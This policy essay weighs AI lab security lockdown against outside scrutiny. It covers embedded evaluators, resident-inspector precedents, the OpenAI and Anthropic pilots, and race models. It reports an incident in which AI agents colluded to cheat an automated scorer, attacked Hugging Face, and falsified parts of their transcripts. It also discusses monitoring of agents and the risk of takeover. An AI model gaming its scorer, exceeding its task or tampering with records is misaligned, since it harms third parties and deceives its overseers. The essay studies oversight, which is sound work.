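Charnock and colleagues think the main benefit of embedding evaluators is deeper access to sensitive information under tighter security. Remote access at AL2 or AL3 means sending valuable credentials over the internet to organisations that may be much easier to hack than the lab. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator in the lab's offices can work on the lab's computers, where the lab logs their activity, and have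 any notes checked before taking them out.

Evaluators still leave with whatever they have learned, and they may overhear things unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate rooms, vetting, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised. With strong restrictions like these, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. That is a good argument against refusing evaluators while hiring hundreds of researchers, though evaluators still add some risk because they come in addition to the employees.

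Labs have other reasons to hesitate. Evaluators may find something embarrassing, and a court could order them to hand over their records. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, only the labs that take part bear these risks. Charnock and colleagues mention one remedy, a clause that lets the lab withdraw before the findings come out. It is not worth adopting, because if labs could withdraw quietly, the public would hear mainly about the assessments that went well.

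### Inspectors who stay for years

Regulators have long stationed people inside the industries they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules give inspectors the same immediate access as the plant's regular employees and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. These rules are legally binding, and an operator that refused access would risk its licence.

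Resident inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the Commission had inspectors stationed, found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. About 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one trading unit lost some $6 billion. Senate investigators later found that the bank had omitted important data about the unit from its reports to the examiners. Inspectors who work alongside a company can also come to share its point of view, which is one reason the Commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant.

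Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have less access than inspectors at American power plants. They may visit only agreed points in a facility, officials of the inspected country may accompany them, and the country can reject individual inspectors. Governments negotiated these terms to protect their secrets from foreigners. So far, the arrangements at AI labs resemble these terms more than the rules for American power plants.

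### The first two assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. There was at least one that an outsider unfamiliar with the company's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice. The pilot was too small to cover everything that matters, such as whether people act on the alarms in time.

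The second followed the Hugging Face incident. On 8 July OpenAI began an experiment in which tens of thousands of AI agents attempted hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some, mostly those given an impossible task by mistake, found a way to communicate. Around 1,200 joined an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They shared ways to cheat the automated scorer, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked.

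Investigators later read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers. Many also wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

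OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. They worked at OpenAI for six days, after planning for two, and took no payment. Under the terms described in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the company could remove any non-public information except the general scope and conditions of the work. They reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text.

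According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the evaluators published a 91-page report on the same day that OpenAI published its own 37-page account.

Being on site let the three investigators ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and obtain a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved inadequate. But they had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, or about 72 a day each, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The transcripts were incomplete, agents had falsified small parts of some of them, and the investigators could not question the model involved.

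The larger limit was the scope OpenAI set, which covered only 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier episodes during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why OpenAI had failed to prevent it, which is the question an inspector of the lab's practices would have started with.

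In another exercise in the autumn, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found gaps, and OpenAI has since widened the monitoring.

### Promises in September

Details of the break-in led labs to commit publicly to embedded evaluation, which had been a research proposal. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would host embedded evaluators on a continuing basis whether or not its rivals did. On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

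Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership on 18 September with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including watching models in training and speaking directly to staff. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the evaluators as a substitute for publishing everything, since some evidence about risk would help criminals or competitors.

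Funding is a weak point. Anthropic is paying Accenture to assess it, though the company has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also earns fees by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that halted a popular model could hurt its other work. METR is more independent because it takes no payment from labs for its assessments and relies on donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August. Accenture and Anthropic plan to spend far more.

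Both labs also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding agreement whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker than Altman's because a company could keep it without giving any outsider the same access as an employee.

### What OpenAI's pilots allow

On 22 September OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. They include checking whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up, whether teams keep to the conditions in those cases, and whether training rewards deception. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, adds that labs would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

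The pilots themselves came on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
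- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's pilot involves much more work than METR's pilot at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation, which together took about 33 working days. Six people working full time for four months would put in more than 500.

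Goodfire's role is the least like inspection. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

The seven questions in the GovAI paper are a useful yardstick for the pilots. The middle column gives the paper's recommendations.

| Question | Recommendation | OpenAI's November pilots |
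|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment | Mainly alignment and whether misbehaviour would show; a further METR test of monitoring is provisional |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees who do similar work; the lab explains any refusal | From selected models and records; conversations mostly with pre-approved staff |
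| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | During the agreed period |
| What terms apply? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed in advance; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access |
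| What does the public learn? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with only sensitive material removed | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce, after OpenAI has had the chance to request redactions |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

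Two of the four assessors have said publicly that the terms fall short. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. Apollo has said its terms don't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

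Access to staff is the most disputed term. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

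The rule about approaches from staff is the hardest to defend. An employee with a routine explanation can easily go through the company, but one who thinks managers are ignoring a problem has good reason not to, particularly after the October dismissals of safety staff, including METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and had a way to get statements from the company about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

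Some caution is reasonable in a first attempt, and Transluce has agreed with OpenAI on plans for a broader assessment in early 2027. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and offered less in November. Mowshowitz points out that the company presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. His reading of this as a retreat seems fair, as does his view that OpenAI deserves credit for choosing capable critics when nobody had forced it to.

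### The right to describe the limits

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's earlier contracts with testers. Testers needed written approval before they published anything, and the contract terms were confidential, so an outsider reading a favourable report had no reliable way to learn what the testers had agreed not to say.

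Apollo can now explain its conditions and limitations in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

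These rights make a report easier to judge, because a reader who knows that Transluce asked for certain records and did not get them can discount its conclusions accordingly. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board similarly reports refused requests to Congress, but it is also legally entitled to the material, while Transluce can only appeal to OpenAI's executives and board committee. That committee will receive the full report without redactions, so people with authority over the company will see anything removed from the public version.

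### What embedding can replace

Embedded evaluators could replace much of what Kokotajlo wanted from public safety cases, at least for claims about a lab's conduct. A few competent people with access can settle factual questions such as whether OpenAI's monitors cover a particular experiment or whether a team ignored an alarm, which even a thousand academics without access could not do.

Embedded evaluators are a much poorer substitute for large numbers of people looking for faults by different methods. METR has now worked inside both leading labs, and METR and Apollo have done much of the field's outside work on misalignment. If they share a mistaken idea about what scheming looks like, they will carry it into every lab that admits them. Labs could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators and including some from outside the AI safety field, as Anthropic may do if its early talks with Hugging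 Face succeed.

Other researchers cannot fully replicate this work, because they will be able to rerun some of Transluce's tests on released models but not on the unreleased models that lockdown hides. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and each one working inside a lab is one fewer doing public research. Charnock and colleagues accept that the burden falls more heavily on evaluators than on labs, because few organisations can do this work, but they expect demand to enlarge the field over time. For now, a lab could technically keep its promises by occupying the people best able to criticise it.

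### Under classification

Embedding works well under the mildest form of lockdown, in which a company tightens its own security. This makes remote testing harder but has little effect on evaluators who already work on the company's machines under its rules. Embedding could even work under SL5 if the lab included the evaluators among the few people it admits.

Government limits on access are a greater threat, because another order like the June 2026 directive would shut out foreign evaluators already working inside the labs. Officials could exempt approved evaluators, but someone would have to ask for the exemption before an emergency.

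Evaluators with clearances could still work in a classified project. The Skipjack reviewers and the Drell panel did, and both published conclusions. But evaluators would find it much harder to keep the right to describe limits on their access. Today OpenAI can redact Transluce's evidence but cannot stop Transluce from saying that something is missing. A government could classify the list of refused requests, and an evaluator who disclosed it could lose a clearance or go to prison.

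Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take serious concerns to a government body when a company's board has failed to act. In a government-run project, that might mean reporting to the people who run it, so evaluators would need a right to report to an agency with no part in the project or to Congress, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does.

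## What the balance depends on

Every arrangement for outside scrutiny weakens security somewhat, even when the evaluators never remove any files from the lab. Whether the scrutiny is worth the added risk depends on how likely outsiders are to prevent a catastrophe and how much safety a lab or country loses when its rivals catch up.

### What a lead is worth

A lead makes misalignment less dangerous only if the leading lab uses some of it to proceed more cautiously rather than to get further ahead. Supporters of lockdown usually assume that a leader would do this, and in 2026 labs began to show how much of a lead they were willing to give up.

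On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is about 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead.

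But the delay will barely change when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have.

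That estimate measures time, but the delay could still make the next model safer. Anthropic may do six more weeks of alignment work on the model before training starts, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the run further if necessary.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's model gives these median delays for the two policies, assuming labs followed them throughout the period of rapid progress. The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the others from Lifland.

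| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in his September essay that pacing would gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock point out that the new proposals would not.

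The value of protecting a lead depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, a few months spent well could make a large difference, and a lead of that length would be worth protecting. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If that is right, even perfect security would not protect a long enough lead.

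Having a lead also doesn't make a developer careful. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay about how a handful of safety staff could help at a reckless company, calls it "pretty plausible" that a clear leader in AI would be the reckless one. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if countries cooperated closely and took about ten years over the transition, and at 75% if almost nobody made an effort on safety. These are one researcher's judgements, but they indicate how much some experts think depends on how people use their time.

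Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab that announces a pause is really giving up some of its lead. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some new models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. Evaluators with employee-level access could settle this by checking which training runs are under way. So even people who value the lead above everything else have a reason to want some outsiders to have that access.

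### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability *c* at random between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

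A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, ability counts for much more than cutting corners. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

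If every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is its lead divided by the enmity. With total enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

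This is a precise version of Aschenbrenner's argument, because in the model a longer lead makes the winner safer. The model also contains an argument for secrecy, since the danger is lowest when no team knows anything about capabilities, including its own. These chances of disaster follow from the formulas in the report:

| Teams and conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
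|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, total enmity, ability matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (*e* = 0.5, μ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, half the enmity, ability matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, total enmity, ability matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about where teams stand in the race is dangerous because they can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak knows it will lose unless it takes risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. A team without this information has to consider that it might win anyway, in which case cutting corners only adds danger.

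Lockdown could not create the safest condition, because labs test their own models and know roughly how good they are. At most, it could stop them from knowing how good each other's models are. With two teams, total enmity and a high μ, that would lower the chance of disaster from 42% to 33%, but with half the enmity and a low μ, it would raise the chance from 67% to 78%. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that labs should share more in some conditions and less in others. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so harder for teams to agree to slow down.

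A more serious gap for the lockdown dispute is that every team in the model knows exactly how risky its AI is, because it chose the risk itself. No team mistakenly believes that its AI is safe, which is the outcome Kokotajlo thinks most likely. The model also leaves out outside checkers, published safety evidence and theft, so it can't show whether secrecy about *safety* helps or harms. Bostrom (2017) took up that question in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* and thought that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good. He was more doubtful about openness on source code, science and possibly capabilities, since it could make the race so close that the winner would have no time for any safety method that caused a delay.

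*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that tested part of the theory on people. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The analysis covered 338 participants.

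The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that cautious people would play more safely than others. The data supported neither prediction. Looking for other patterns, they found that participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had. Falling behind made unsafe choices more common and being ahead made them less common, though the effect of being ahead was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The results fit the idea that a comfortable lead makes people more careful. But the researchers found the pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed, and a participant in a short game has little in common with a company spending billions of dollars.

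### Whether security makes racing pay

Strong security may also make the race more attractive to enter. If anyone could steal a new model the day a lab finished it, the lab would struggle to earn back the cost of training, a government that paid for it would gain no lasting advantage, and few people would invest much. Each improvement in security moves the world a little closer to the opposite case, where nobody can steal anything and the first lab or country to build AGI could keep the whole benefit. Everyone would then have a stronger reason to get there first.

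Investors' behavior doesn't fit this argument. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round in 2025, when no lab could have kept out a determined state. Investors were probably not deterred because a company would lose few customers if a foreign intelligence service stole its models, as American businesses would not buy AI from that service. The argument applies better to governments, because a military technology is worth much less to a country once its rival has it too.

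The race model helps show why the overall effect is uncertain. Better security lengthens the lead, Δ, but it also raises the enmity, *e*, because a losing team that can't copy the winner loses more. Suppose, with invented figures, that lockdown increases the lead from 0.20 to 0.30. The leader's safety level rises from 0.50 to 0.60 if enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but falls to 0.43 if enmity rises to 0.7.

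Security could also upset the balance between states by making espionage harder. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the fear that one country could gain a decisive advantage, and note that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A state that expects to steal whatever it lacks has less reason to panic or strike first.

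Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the sabotage standoff Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe works only if security is strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. SL5 would end the standoff, which might be good, since Barnett and Scher also rate the standoff's risk of war as high.

Model weights still need protection, because criminals and terrorists could use a stolen model too. But lockdown will not calm a race simply by protecting the leader.

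### A worked example

An illustrative calculation helps to show where the two sides disagree. Its figures are invented, and it compares a locked-down lab with the same lab after it has admitted some outside groups. It uses six quantities:

- ***u*** is the chance that a model has a dangerous fault and insiders miss it.
- ***d*** is each outside group's chance of finding such a fault.
- ***k*** is the number of outside groups.
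- ***a*** is the chance that the lab, or somebody with power over it, acts on a finding.
- ***t*** is how much the outsiders add to the chance of theft.
- ***h*** is how much losing the lead adds to the chance of catastrophe.

If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*. Assume also that a dangerous fault leads to catastrophe unless somebody acts on it, and that a theft costs the lab its lead. Outsiders then make a catastrophe less likely if

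*u* × *a* × (1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*) > *t* × *h*

If *u* = 0.10, *d* = 0.2, *k* = 5, *a* = 1, *t* = 0.10 and *h* = 0.2, five groups have a 67% chance of finding the fault, so admitting them lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 6.7 percentage points. The extra theft risk raises it by 2 points, so the lab should let them in. The table changes one or two of these values at a time.

| Change to the starting figures | Risk removed (points) | Risk added (points) |
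|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Outsiders are weak (*d* = 0.05) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Labs seldom act (*a* = 0.3) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Outsiders are weak and labs seldom act | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Half of all such faults are invisible to every group | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Secure access (*t* = 0.02) | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| Rivals agree to slow down (*h* = 0.05) | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Losing the lead is very dangerous (*h* = 0.5) | 6.7 | 5.0 |
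| Outsiders are weak and losing the lead is very dangerous | 2.3 | 5.0 |

Because the inputs are guesses, differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful. The example is useful for finding which guesses most affect the result.

### How likely outsiders are to find something

Nobody can observe *u*. A figure of 0.10 is probably too high for the models of summer 2026, since METR called their risk low mainly because their capabilities were limited. But *u* should rise as models improve. If the other starting figures stay the same, outsiders are worth admitting whenever *u* is above about 0.03.

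Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Both were worried about future models, and neither was estimating the chance that colleagues would miss a fault, but their remarks are still a good reason not to set *u* close to zero for the next few generations of models.

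The value of *d* depends mostly on access. A group that can only ask a model questions might have a *d* near zero for a fault that the model hides, as the British institute's experiment with deliberately underperforming models suggests. Labs could measure *d* by planting hidden faults in some models, giving them to outside groups without saying what was wrong, and counting how many faults each group found. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but the result would be better than a guess.

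The groups may also miss the same faults. In the starting example, each group has an independent 20% chance of finding the fault, so enough groups would almost certainly find it. Now suppose that half of all such faults are invisible to every group, perhaps because they all use the same tests, and that each group has a 40% chance of finding any other fault. Each group's average chance is still 20%, but five groups now find the fault only 46% of the time, and no number of groups could raise that above 50%. A lab would then gain more from one group with a different method than from ten more of the same kind.

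Each additional group removes less risk than the one before, even if the groups are independent. Suppose that each one adds two points to the chance of theft, which at *h* = 0.2 raises catastrophe risk by 0.4 points. The first group removes 2 points of that risk, the sixth about 0.7 and the eighth just over 0.4. The ninth removes about 0.3, less than it adds, so it is not worth admitting. On these figures, a small number of good evaluators is better than the ten thousand researchers in Kokotajlo's 2025 proposal. Kokotajlo could answer that a bigger crowd brings more variety, and that each member would have much less access to anything worth stealing.

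### Whether anyone acts

The starting figures optimistically assume that a lab always acts on a finding. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, but no lab has yet had to respond to an outside finding that its best model was scheming. Sandia's warnings about older nuclear weapons took 16 years to have their full effect.

The race affects *a*, the chance that a lab acts on a warning. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. This gives supporters of lockdown their best reply to the example, since a warning is of little use to a lab if competition keeps it from stopping. However, the effect is small at the starting figures. Suppose that a lab always acts on a warning while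 it is ahead, but only 30% of the time after a theft. If outsiders raise the chance of theft by ten percentage points, the average *a* falls only from 1 to 0.93, and the benefit from 6.7 points to 6.3.

A lab can also make acting less risky. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a conditional pause, in which a lab stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. The lab risks a few months of its lead instead of all of it. Irving accepts that the lab would have to decide whether to resume using ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, and that companies are not used to acting on such evidence.

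Public scrutiny probably raises *a*, because a lab can ignore a confidential warning more easily than one that legislators have read. An evaluator who must keep findings confidential may therefore be unlikely to get anyone to deal with a fault, even if they are very likely to find it.

### What theft adds and what it costs

*t* is only the theft risk that outsiders add. If a foreign state already has a 90% chance of stealing a model, outsiders can't add more than ten percentage points. The argument for excluding them therefore gets stronger as the lab's other defences improve. It is weaker for today's labs, which have not shown that they can stop a determined state, than it would be for a lab at SL5.

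Good access arrangements, such as enclaves and embedded assessments, lower *t* without lowering *d* much, while careless ones can make *t* large. At *t* = 0.02, the loss from admitting outsiders falls to 0.4 points, and they are worth admitting even if they are weak. If they are weak and labs also seldom act, the benefit is 0.7 points, which is again close to the loss.

Publishing training methods is different because a rival that can read the method doesn't need to steal it, so *t* can be set to 1. At *h* = 0.2, publication would add 20 points of risk, while scrutiny could remove at most *u*, or 10 points. On these figures, the total research transparency that the AI Futures Project proposes makes sense only if *h* is below 0.10. This explains why the project ties it to an agreement between the United States and China.

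The hardest quantity to estimate is *h*, because it depends on who would catch up and what the leader would have done with the time. A reader of StanislavKrym's post justified Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does, which gives an *h* of 0.2. The reader was thinking of other American labs as well as Chinese ones, and someone who trusts Anthropic less would choose a smaller *h*.

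The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, put the danger of losing much higher, telling reporters that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Part of their concern is what the Chinese government would do with an aligned model, which doesn't depend on whether outsiders find faults in an American one. *h* can reasonably include such harms, but then it also has to include the harms of an unaccountable American project.

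Others think the American lead matters less. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei believes the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and agrees with him. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that an American sprint could provoke it. If they are right, a stolen model would not necessarily start a race, and *h* is smaller than Bessent's remark implies. *h* would also be small if the leader planned to use its lead only to go faster.

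An agreement between rivals to slow down would lower *h* most directly. If both sides limited how quickly they trained new models, a country that lost its lead would face a rival moving at a known pace instead of rushing ahead. The AI Futures Project's plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) says aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, depends on such a deal. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low if countries halt development together and high if the United States races alone in a national project.

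Governments have barely started working toward an agreement to limit AI training. Amodei welcomes an American plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is far short of a limit. Labs would still need security under an agreement, because a country that secretly broke it would gain more from stolen weights than before, since other countries would have stopped advancing. Locking down the weights while staying open about almost everything else would suit such an agreement, because each side would need to see what the other was doing.

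### Which beliefs lead where

People who favour lockdown probably hold several of these beliefs: the labs' own staff would notice most dangerous faults, or outsiders would miss the same faults that staff missed; labs would not act on an outside warning while rivals were close behind; a rival with the same model would be much less careful; and the leader would use its extra months to make AI safer. These beliefs are consistent with each other, and together they support keeping outsiders away from the newest models.

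Someone who favours scrutiny will think that models can hide faults from the people who trained them, that outsiders with deep access would catch a fair share of these faults, and that publicity would make a lab respond. They will also doubt that a few months' lead is worth much, either because alignment will take years or because labs would use the time to extend their lead. If they think secure access would keep the added risk of theft small, they can favour scrutiny without being very optimistic about the other points.

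Many combinations of beliefs fall between these two. At the starting figures, someone who fears China as much as Bessent does and sets *h* at 0.5 should still admit five capable groups, and should insist on secure access because it cuts the harm from 5 points to 1. Someone who thinks labs would ignore the findings should prioritize a law that forces them to respond over adding more evaluators.
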